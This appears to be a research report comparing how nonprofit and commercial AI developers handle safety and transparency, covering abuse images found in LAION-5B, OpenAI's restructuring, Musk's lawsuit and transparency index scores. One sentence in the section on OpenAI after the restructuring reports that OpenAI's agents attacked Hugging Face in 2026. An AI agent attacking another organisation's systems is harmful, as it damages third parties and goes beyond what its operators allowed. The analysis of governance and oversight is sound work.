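Thiel (2023) published the results in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* on 20 December. 404 Media reported that he found 3,226 suspected images, of which outside experts had confirmed 1,008. About 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked no longer worked, so developers who had downloaded the images earlier may have trained on more such images. He guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

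Thiel could do this only because LAION had published its data. He suspected that closed models had the same problem to varying degrees, but nobody outside the companies that built them could check. A scandal at an open developer is therefore poor evidence that it was less careful than a closed one, because an open developer's mistakes are easier to find.

Publishing the data wasn't enough to expose such images. LAION-5B had been public for at least 16 months. Before the study came out, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, which hosted the dataset, wrote that people had spent a lot of time looking for such images and found none. The study's search needed legal permission, specialist tools and several child-protection organisations, which most people who download a dataset don't have.

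LAION could have got the same help from a child-safety organisation before it released anything, and Thiel told Hendrix that this would have let it remove every known abuse image. Instead it relied on its own software and a list of keywords, including "underaged", which people who share such images tend to avoid. Sending all 5.85 billion links to PhotoDNA would have taken 37 years at the usual limit of about five a second. But child-protection groups also keep lists of image fingerprints, which a developer can compare with its own images much faster, as LAION did after the scandal.

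### How LAION responded

LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published its findings. LAION (2023) defended its filters as "rigorous" and invited the Stanford researchers to help improve them. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European privacy law required the immediate deletion of the abuse images.

LAION later complained that it had learned of the findings from journalists only a day before publication, although Stanford had known about the problem for weeks or months. The objection is fair, because security researchers usually warn an organisation privately so that it can act before criminals learn of the weakness. However, Stanford had reported the links to child-protection bodies, which were already working to remove the images from the web (Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation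 Models Trained on Child Abuse*).

LAION's handling of earlier complaints also makes its objection less persuasive. In August 2022 someone reported a LAION-5B entry on Hugging Face because its description seemed to refer to paedophilia. One of the dataset's engineers took seven months to reply that the link was dead and that he had removed the entry anyway, whereas LAION acted within a day when the press was involved. In April 2023 a German photographer asked LAION to leave out his pictures. LAION billed him $979 for making an unjustified copyright claim, according to 404 Media.

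### What the cleaned version changed

LAION published the cleaned dataset, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024. It says it compared the fingerprints of its images with more than 16 million from child-protection groups in Britain and Canada, and with others from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It removed 2,236 links, including the 1,008 that Stanford had confirmed. It also removed 399 links that Human Rights Watch had reported because they might expose children's private information.

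LAION calls 2,236 an upper limit and says the figure refutes claims of many thousands. However, the limit applies only to images that those groups had already recorded and that LAION could match. The match had to be exact, so even a slightly altered image would be missed. Thiel had also looked for altered and unrecorded images, so his higher estimate may still be right.

If LAION had removed only the links to abuse images, anyone with an old copy of the dataset could have compared the two versions and obtained a list of those links. LAION therefore removed about 65 million entries from the main version, most of them because its software and keywords suggested sexual content. About one in 29,000 of the removed entries was a link to abuse images. A stricter version leaves out 176 million entries.

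Researchers now have to give their affiliation and accept conditions before downloading either version. LAION strongly advises against using the data in products, but released it under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use.

The new version couldn't affect models that developers had already trained. Thiel thought most of the harm came from these, and estimated that people had built thousands of models on one version of Stable Diffusion. He knew of at least five recent cases in which people had apparently used such models to make sexual images of schoolchildren. A model trained on adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children can combine the two, so the abuse images in LAION-5B may not have been the main cause, though Thiel wrote in his report that they probably had some influence.

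Companies share the responsibility. Stability AI paid for the dataset, and ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* names Midjourney as another company that used LAION's data. Google, a for-profit company with a closed model, took more care in this case than the nonprofit that had supplied the data. Its researchers trained the first version of their image generator Imagen partly on LAION-400M, examined the dataset, found pornography and racist slurs, and judged it unfit for public use. Google told 404 Media that it never released that version.

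### LAION's video dataset of 2026

In August 2026 LAION released a far larger collection with researchers from several German institutes. Hochlehnert, Nezhurina and colleagues (*LAION-BVD*, 2026) started with 1.3 billion links to online videos and downloaded 80 million of the videos, or 13.5 million hours. They added no safety filters during collection, "as these platforms are moderated for harmful and unsafe content".

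This argument has some merit, since about 97 per cent of the videos come from YouTube, which is probably safer than the web as a whole. But some of the images Thiel found in LAION-5B had also come from large platforms with moderators. He explained that platforms usually check a file when someone uploads it, so they can miss files uploaded before the checks began and abuse that child-protection groups recorded later. LAION's videos cover almost two decades. In 2024 LAION itself had advised anyone building datasets from the web to use fingerprint lists from child-protection groups.

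Hochlehnert and colleagues describe filters that remove short clips, still images and black frames, which would make the data less useful. They also checked 134 video captions by hand and found that 79 per cent were accurate, but they report no similar check for illegal or dangerous material. Cost doesn't seem to have been the obstacle, since they used an AI model to caption 300 million video frames and could probably have screened the same frames.

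LAION has tightened access, however. Only research institutions that accept its terms can download the full videos, and LAION forbids commercial use. These restrictions should reduce careless use, but the links and captioned extracts are still public, and the restrictions don't remove any harmful material from the dataset.

### Answers to the five questions

| | Ai2 (OLMo) | EleutherAI | LAION | Apertus | LawZero |
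|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published its training data? | Yes | Yes | Links and captions for images; full videos for research institutions only | Yes | No model yet |
| Risk assessment before release? | Scores on safety tests | A study of biological risk for its filtered models | An estimate of unsafe content in LAION-400M, which critics disputed | Scores on safety tests | No model yet |
| Outside test first? | None known | Government researchers were partners in the filtering study | None known | None known | No model yet |
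| Way to report harm? | Yes, for personal data | Not established | Yes, but one report waited seven months | Yes, for personal data and copyright | No model yet |
| After criticism? | No dispute as serious as LAION's | Helped build a dataset without pirated books | Withdrew and cleaned LAION-5B, then added no safety filters when collecting videos | No dispute as serious as LAION's | Nothing released to criticise |

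LawZero had not finished Scientist AI by July 2026, so it can't yet provide evidence either way.

The other four did best on publishing data, which most of them exist mainly to do. None is known to have had an independent group test a model or dataset before release, although OpenAI and Anthropic have done this for some of theirs. The table is therefore some evidence that open nonprofits are transparent, but very little that they are more careful.

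### Small models and small budgets

Expecting Ai2 to run the same tests as OpenAI would be unfair. Ai2's largest OLMo model in 2025 had 32 billion parameters and Apertus had 70 billion, while DeepSeek's R1 had 671 billion. Stronger models are already available to download, so if Ai2 has no elaborate plan for catastrophic risks, that may be a sensible use of a small budget.

Size matters much less for other harms. Thiel pointed out that making abusive images takes little computing power, and that people can even train models to do it at home. LAION-5B, a dataset rather than a model, contributed to some of the most serious harm connected with any open release.

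Limited funding explains only some of what went wrong at LAION. LAION is right that a nonprofit with limited resources "cannot single-handedly rectify all publicly available online information", but child-protection groups were willing to share their fingerprints, and a seven-month wait for a reply had little to do with computing costs. EleutherAI's study also suggests that filtering can take little compute compared with training.

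Public money can also buy a lot of computing. EuroHPC JU's *LAIONsynthscale* records a March 2026 grant to a LAION project of 4.56 million node hours on a Spanish supercomputer. A node is a server with several processors. The grant is enough to run about 520 of them continuously for a year, but it is still tiny compared with Anthropic's computing commitments.

Nonprofits often depend on companies for computing and data storage. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the processors that EleutherAI used to develop its filters, Hugging Face stores LAION's data, and Nvidia has given LawZero computing power. Donors can also benefit from the work. Stability AI funded a LAION dataset and then used it to train its own products, while LAION took most of the blame for the dataset's contents.

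### Whether nonprofits have faced the same pressure

None of these five developers has had to decide whether to delay a leading model for safety at the risk of losing customers to a competitor. OpenAI came closer to facing that decision while it was still a nonprofit, but it soon took on investors. LAION withdrew its best-known dataset for eight months, which must have hurt its standing among researchers, but LAION had no sales to lose and many people already had copies.

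Nonprofits also compete, though not for profit. Thiel told Fortune (2023) that many AI projects were "effectively rushed to market" because the field was so competitive. LAION wanted to give researchers an open alternative before a few companies controlled all the large datasets, and a slow release can feel like a failure to an organisation with that goal, even when no money is at stake. Researchers also reward a dataset's size and usefulness more readily than careful checking.

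LawZero may be the first of the five to face a choice like the one large companies face. If Scientist AI works, LawZero will probably need far more computing power, and the companies that could supply it may want results quickly. LawZero would then have to decide how long to keep testing while less cautious developers release their own systems.

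## Companies that changed legal form or release policy

Ai2 and OpenAI differ in budget, workforce and customers as well as in legal form. A company that changes its legal form, or stops releasing its models, keeps most of its staff and customers from one month to the next. If its behaviour then changes, the new form or policy is more likely to be the cause than it would be if two organisations were being compared.

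The effect of a change in legal form or release policy is easier to judge when similar companies didn't make the change. Suppose a company's transparency score falls by 30 points after it stops releasing weights, while the scores of companies that kept their policies fall by 10. Something that affected all of them, such as stricter questions or a wave of copyright lawsuits, probably accounts for 10 of the 30 points, and the policy change might explain the other 20.

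This reasoning can still mislead if something else also changed at the company. Companies often change their legal form because they are growing and need money, and growth can make them more secretive under any form. New leaders may change both the legal form and the safety practices. New laws can make a company publish more even as it becomes less willing to. Knowing the order of events helps, because a change can't explain something that happened before it, unless the company was already preparing for the change.

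### OpenAI takes on investors

OpenAI first changed its legal form in March 2019, when it set up a for-profit company under the nonprofit's control because donations could not pay for the computing and staff it wanted.

Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, describes protections that OpenAI added besides the cap on investors' returns. Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the company, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to agree in writing that the Charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result.

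Altman later said that OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough money as a nonprofit, and needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much". This defence is reasonable, because a charity that can't afford to train leading models has little influence over how others build them. But in 2017 he had said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". After 2019 it had investors to consider, even if its rules put them second.

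OpenAI became more open at first after it created a for-profit company in March 2019 to raise money from investors, which is not what we would expect if investors make a developer more secretive straight away. It had withheld the full GPT-2 that February, but published the weights in November. It became more closed in 2020, when it offered GPT-3 only as a service, though it still published the model's size and described its training data. The need to sell something to satisfy investors may explain the service, but OpenAI had predicted in its 2018 Charter, before it had any investors, that it would publish less.

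### OpenAI withholds the details of GPT-4

In March 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing the model's size, the computing power used to train it or how the company had assembled the training data, citing both competition and safety. OpenAI's nonprofit had by then controlled the company for four years, so the company became less transparent without changing its legal form.

Stanford CRFM scored GPT-4 that October in the first edition of its transparency index, along with nine other companies' models.

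| Share of indicators met, October 2023 | GPT-4 | Meta's Llama 2 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Computing | 14% | 57% | 17% |
| Methods | 50% | 75% | 48% |
| Risks | 57% | 57% | 24% |
| Safeguards | 60% | 60% | 26% |
| Rules for users | 80% | 40% | 44% |

OpenAI disclosed about as much as the average company on how it made its model, and more than twice as much on risks and safeguards. This pattern fits the safety explanation fairly well, because a developer worried about a race would hide what helps others build a similar model and publish what helps the public judge the danger.

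The pattern also fits the commercial explanation, because a company loses little by describing its safety tests but might help competitors by describing its methods. That spring, Sutskever said competition was the reason at the time for closing models. Since 2019, OpenAI had also launched ChatGPT, and some of its leading researchers had left to found Anthropic. Nonprofit control didn't prevent the secrecy, but its effect is hard to separate from those of growth and new staff.

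### The board dismisses Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Greg Brockman lost his position as board chair and resigned from the company. Microsoft offered jobs to both men and to any colleagues who wanted to follow, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to go. Altman returned five days after his dismissal. Of the four directors who had removed him, only Adam D'Angelo stayed on the board.

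The crisis changed who sat on OpenAI's board and how likely future directors were to think they could dismiss Altman, but OpenAI's legal form and release policy stayed the same. The crisis is therefore more a test of mission guardians than of nonprofit status, and Fried and Reiter treat it as one of two failures of such guardians.

People disagree about whether the dispute was about safety. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI reported the firm's conclusion that the directors had acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. In May, Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. Both accounts could be true, since directors can't oversee safety if they can't trust what they are told about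 it, even when no particular product worries them.

After the crisis, OpenAI strengthened its safety work in some ways and weakened it in others. It published its first safety framework a month later. In May 2024 it broke up its ten-month-old team studying how to control AI more capable than people, and Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". In September the nonprofit's board gave its Safety and Security Committee authority to oversee how the company developed and released models.

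OpenAI's transparency score hardly changed, from 48 out of 100 in October 2023 to 49 in May 2024, both times for GPT-4. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) reports that the average company's score rose from 37 to 58 over the same period, largely because companies published new information in reports they prepared for the index. OpenAI took part but disclosed almost nothing new. The new board is unlikely to be the reason, since even before the crisis OpenAI had disclosed little about how it made GPT-4.

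### The campaign to keep nonprofit control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation (PBC) that its nonprofit would no longer control. The nonprofit would receive shares and spend the proceeds on charitable work in areas such as health, education and science. According to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI's leaders said they needed the change to attract more investment.

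Not for Private Gain asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. It argued that OpenAI's legal purpose was to make sure AGI benefits humanity, and that building AGI was only one way to pursue that purpose. It said the nonprofit's directors could not properly sell their control over a leading AI company, because that control would serve the purpose better than any amount of money.

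The argument depends on how useful the nonprofit's control is. If the nonprofit can stop a dangerous release, no grant to a hospital is a good substitute. If employees and investors can overrule it in practice, as they did in 2023, a fund worth tens of billions of dollars might do more good. The signatories could answer that weak control is a reason to strengthen it. If the nonprofit had given up control, the attorneys general would also have lost most of their say over the company.

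On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It still planned to remove the cap on investors' profits, explaining that the cap had made sense when one AGI project seemed likely to dominate but not in a world with many. Ten days later, OpenAI's lawyers answered a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations. They wrote in *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) that the petitioners had "serious misconceptions" about OpenAI's charitable focus and its commitment to its founding principles.

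Five of the campaigners welcomed the May announcement as a sign that the nonprofit's board was listening, but thought it left the main problem unsolved. Their second letter, Not for Private Gain (2025), pointed out that a PBC's directors must balance profit and purpose no matter who appoints them. The nonprofit could dismiss directors who favoured profit, but their replacements would have the same duty and might make the same choice. By contrast, the old company's operating agreement had put the mission first in every decision.

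The second letter therefore asked that the PBC's founding certificate put the mission above all other interests. It also asked that the nonprofit have the power to dismiss the company's directors and executives, or that OpenAI set up some other independent way to enforce the mission.

### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The company became a PBC, and the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. The two attorneys general agreed not to object, on conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The campaigners had listed six safeguards in April, and the restructuring affected each differently.

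| Safeguard before the restructuring | Position since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| The mission comes before profit | Only on safety and security matters |
| The attorneys general can enforce the duty to the mission | They supervise the nonprofit's directors, who can dismiss the company's directors |
| Investors' profits have a cap | No cap |
| Most directors are independent | Kept, though the company's board judges who is independent |
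| AGI will belong to the nonprofit | Not among the conditions, which give the nonprofit access to the company's technology |
| OpenAI will stop competing with a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI, and help it | Kept in the Charter, whose principles the company must use |

The nonprofit's power over the company comes from a special class of shares, not from its 26 per cent stake. While it holds those shares, it alone appoints and removes the company's directors. Only the nonprofit's board can decide to give the shares up.

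Some of the conditions are stronger than the earlier arrangements. The Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The nonprofit's board granted the committee its powers by written resolution in 2024. The company must now also sign a contract recognising the committee's right to approve safety decisions, and California must receive advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend the company's board meetings but can't be a director.

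OpenAI's senior managers must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and its nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's control or mission. The attorney general can hire experts to review such a change at the nonprofit's expense, which partly answers the objection that attorneys general have too few staff to supervise a large charity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, said OpenAI had committed to a structure "that requires primacy for safety and security".

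Critics still had many objections, as the headline of CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) shows. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff told Bloomberg Law that the attorneys general could not "sanitize OpenAI's unlawful conduct through a hastily arranged deal" (*Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring*, 2025). "Hastily" seems unfair, since Delaware's review had lasted more than a year and involved an outside financial adviser.

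A better objection is that the nonprofit and the company can have nearly the same directors. The conditions require only two of the nonprofit's directors to stay off the company's board, and OpenAI had a year to arrange this. Directors who serve on both boards must attend yearly training on their separate duties, but they would still be supervising themselves. People could also disagree about what counts as a safety matter under the mission-only rule. For example, a decision about advertising or military customers could greatly affect the public without obviously being a safety matter.

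OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which is more than Delaware law requires of a PBC. But *The State of Social Enterprise and the Law, 2025–2026*, from the Grunin Center at New York University's law school, notes that nobody specified what OpenAI must measure or what it should compare the results with. OpenAI can therefore choose its own measures, and it can probably find some that show improvement.

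*The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, a critical essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the new measures weaker than the old nonprofit control, under which profit in theory had no influence on decisions. It also acknowledges that OpenAI had a series of scandals under that control. OpenAI gave up a strong duty that nobody had managed to enforce and accepted a narrower one that more people monitor.

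### OpenAI after the restructuring

OpenAI's transparency had already fallen before the restructuring. Wan and colleagues gave it 35 points in 2025, down from 49 a year earlier. They based the 2025 score on the o3 model and on discussions with the company that ended in September. In its document for GPT-4, OpenAI had explained how reviewers and automated systems looked for misuse, and when it would warn, suspend or ban a user. Its document for o3 had little about this. The new legal form can't have directly caused the decline, although OpenAI had been planning the change since 2024.

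In February 2026, the Pentagon offered Anthropic and OpenAI similar contracts, an early test of the new structure. Anthropic refused because it wanted stronger protection against mass surveillance of Americans and against fully autonomous weapons, and the government declared it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI accepted after adding a restriction of its own, and said its contract had stronger safeguards than any earlier agreement for classified work. The Grunin Center concludes that public benefit corporation (PBC) status did not constrain either company. That seems right, since two PBCs made opposite decisions and each could defend its decision by its stated purpose.

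The events of summer and autumn 2026 are harder to interpret. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, nine months after the restructuring. OpenAI later slowed some training and delayed a model over safety concerns, which is consistent with a rule that puts safety before profit. But Anthropic, which had no such rule, also slowed some of its training. More capable models probably explain both the incidents and the caution better than OpenAI's legal form does.

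California's access did not prevent a conflict either. OpenAI had promised to give the attorney general's office timely information about its operations, but a year later the office accused it of answering subpoenas inadequately. The attorney general's lawsuit is not based on the special conditions, so it may provide little evidence of how well they work.

### Musk v. Altman

The jury in Musk's lawsuit did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. Musk said he had given $38 million to a charity that Altman and Brockman then turned into a business worth $800 billion. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that his lawyer, Steven Molo, compared this to a museum gift shop taking over the museum and selling the Picassos. Altman and Brockman testified that Musk had demanded control, stopped funding OpenAI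 when they refused, and sued only after starting a competitor.

In April 2026, shortly before the trial, Musk changed what he was asking for. He asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, undo the restructuring and return any recovered money to the charity instead of paying it to Musk. The change may have been sincere, or it may have been meant to make Musk a more sympathetic plaintiff.

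On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. His claim of breach of charitable trust had a three-year time limit, and he had filed the case in August 2024. OpenAI argued that he had known enough to sue by 2019, when it created the for-profit company. Musk replied that the breach was complete only in 2023, when a $10 billion investment by Microsoft removed the cap on profits. That date is doubtful, because in May 2025 OpenAI was still describing the removal of the cap as a plan.

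The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026). Molo said he planned to appeal and stressed that the jury had made no finding on the breach itself.

The jury decided only when Musk should have sued. It did not decide whether OpenAI owed its donors a duty to remain a charity, or whether it had broken one. William Savitt, who led OpenAI's defence, called the decision "substantive" and said the jury had rejected Musk's stories. He is partly right, because the jurors had to decide which account of the timing to believe. The verdict is good for OpenAI's investors, but it provides almost no evidence about the quality of the restructuring.

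### xAI gives up its benefit status

xAI, the competitor Musk founded, was a Nevada benefit corporation from April 2023 to May 2024. Nevada requires such companies to publish annual reports on their public benefit, though they may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information. The Future of Life Institute describes this duty but mentions no report from xAI. The company held the status for only about 13 months, so it probably owed the public one report at most.

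xAI's disclosure was poor after the change. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the usual document describing the model's risks and tests, and published one about six weeks later. Its final safety framework also came out that August, three months later than it had promised. It scored 14 out of 100 in that year's transparency index, level with Midjourney in last place.

Critics can fairly say that xAI quietly dropped a public commitment and kept using the label in court. The company seems not to have noticed that it had lost the status, so it probably did not value it.

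Dropping benefit status did not necessarily make xAI less careful. The company had published no safety framework while it was a benefit corporation. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, the same month it gave up the status, it promised to write one, so its safety commitments arguably became more detailed afterwards. Its stated public benefit had never mentioned the dangers of AI, and Stanford's transparency index did not cover the company before 2025. The company also grew quickly and, after publishing the weights of Grok-1, kept its flagship closed. These changes make xAI a weak test of the effects of legal form, though it is good evidence that a company can abandon benefit status easily.

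### Meta and Mistral

Meta and Mistral remained ordinary companies, so a change of legal form can't explain changes in their behaviour. Between 2024 and 2025, Meta's score on the transparency index fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18. The index had many new questions in 2025, but of the other seven companies in both editions, five lost only 2 to 14 points and two gained.

Mistral has published the weights of some models and withheld others, so its lower index score in 2025 is not a clear case of a company closing its models and then disclosing less. The 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, and the 2025 score was for Mistral Medium 3, which customers could use only as a service. Mistral had already started selling a closed model, Mistral Large, in February 2024, the same month it prepared its report on Mistral 7B for the index. It published the weights of Mistral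 Large's successor in July 2024, kept Medium 3 closed in May 2025, and published the weights of Mistral Large 3 that December. It was still releasing the weights of its largest models in late 2026.

Mistral never made a single switch from open to closed. In 2024 it chose a model that suited it for the researchers to score. In 2025 it didn't take part, so the researchers chose the model. It also stopped preparing its own report, which matters because new information in companies' reports had raised the average score by 14.2 points in 2024.

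These differences don't explain the whole fall. Anthropic also stopped preparing its own report in 2025 and lost only 5 points, though it discussed its score with the researchers at length. Mistral earned 15 points in 2024 for disclosing what went into its model, such as data and computing, and none in 2025. A company can publish such information without releasing any weights. Mistral lost about 5 points at most as a direct result of withholding the weights, and probably lost more by choosing to disclose less.

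Mistral's defenders could say that a small company has more important work for its staff than answering a university's 100 questions. Mistral also gave outsiders a strong model to examine by publishing Mistral Large 3. Critics can reply that IBM and Writer answered the same questions and still found customers.

Meta's transparency score fell before the company changed its release policy. The score fell while its flagship model was Llama 4, whose weights it had published in April 2025. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it chose to open-source, and in 2026 the company moved to closed flagship models. That move can't have caused the earlier fall in transparency, but a more commercial strategy might have caused both.

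Wan and colleagues found that Meta's score fell in every area, by 8 points for what went into the model, 13 for the model itself and 8 for its use. For Llama 2, Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent, such as help with crime or unqualified medical advice, but it published no such list for Llama 4. It also said that it used 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total hours, but not the number of chips. Meta prepared its own report in both years, so a missing report can't explain the drop.

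Legal risk may partly explain why Meta disclosed less about its model in 2025. Companies face copyright lawsuits over their training data, and Wan and colleagues think this discourages disclosure. But the lawsuits don't explain why Meta stopped listing forbidden behaviour, and other companies with similar legal worries lost far fewer points. Meta did promise more about safety that year by publishing a safety framework.

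IBM and AI21 Labs moved in the opposite direction, from closed flagships in the 2024 index to open ones in 2025. IBM's score rose from 64 to 95, while AI21's fell slightly, to 66, which suggests that releasing weights does not reliably make a company more transparent. The five companies whose flagships stayed closed lost about 2 points on average, but their changes ranged from a loss of 14 at OpenAI to a gain of 16 at Writer.

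The estimated effect of closing a flagship model depends heavily on which companies Mistral is compared with. Mistral lost 35 more transparency points than the average company that was closed in both years, but only 8 more than Meta, which was open in both. Stanford HAI attributes most differences in transparency to how much each company chooses to prioritise it, and these cases support that view.

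### The changes side by side

| Change | What stayed constant | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI adds a capped-profit company, 2019 | Nonprofit control and the Charter | GPT-2 went from closed to open-weight; no index existed yet |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's technical details, 2023 | Nonprofit control and the capped-profit company | GPT-4 met 14% of indicators on computing and 57% on risks |
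| OpenAI's board dismisses Altman and loses most of its members, 2023 | Legal form and a closed flagship | Transparency score went from 48 to 49 |
| OpenAI's company becomes a PBC, 2025 | Nonprofit control and a closed flagship | The fall in transparency from 49 to 35 came before the change |
| xAI drops benefit status, 2024 | Private ownership and Musk's leadership | No score in Stanford's index before 2025, then 14; Grok 4's safety document came six weeks late |
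| Mistral's scored flagship goes from open to closed, 2024 to 2025 | Legal form | Transparency score fell from 55 to 18 |
| Meta moves to closed flagships, 2026 | Legal form | The fall in transparency from 60 to 31 came before the change |
| IBM's and AI21's scored flagships go from closed to open, 2024 to 2025 | Legal form and a focus on business customers | IBM rose from 64 to 95; AI21 fell slightly, to 66 |
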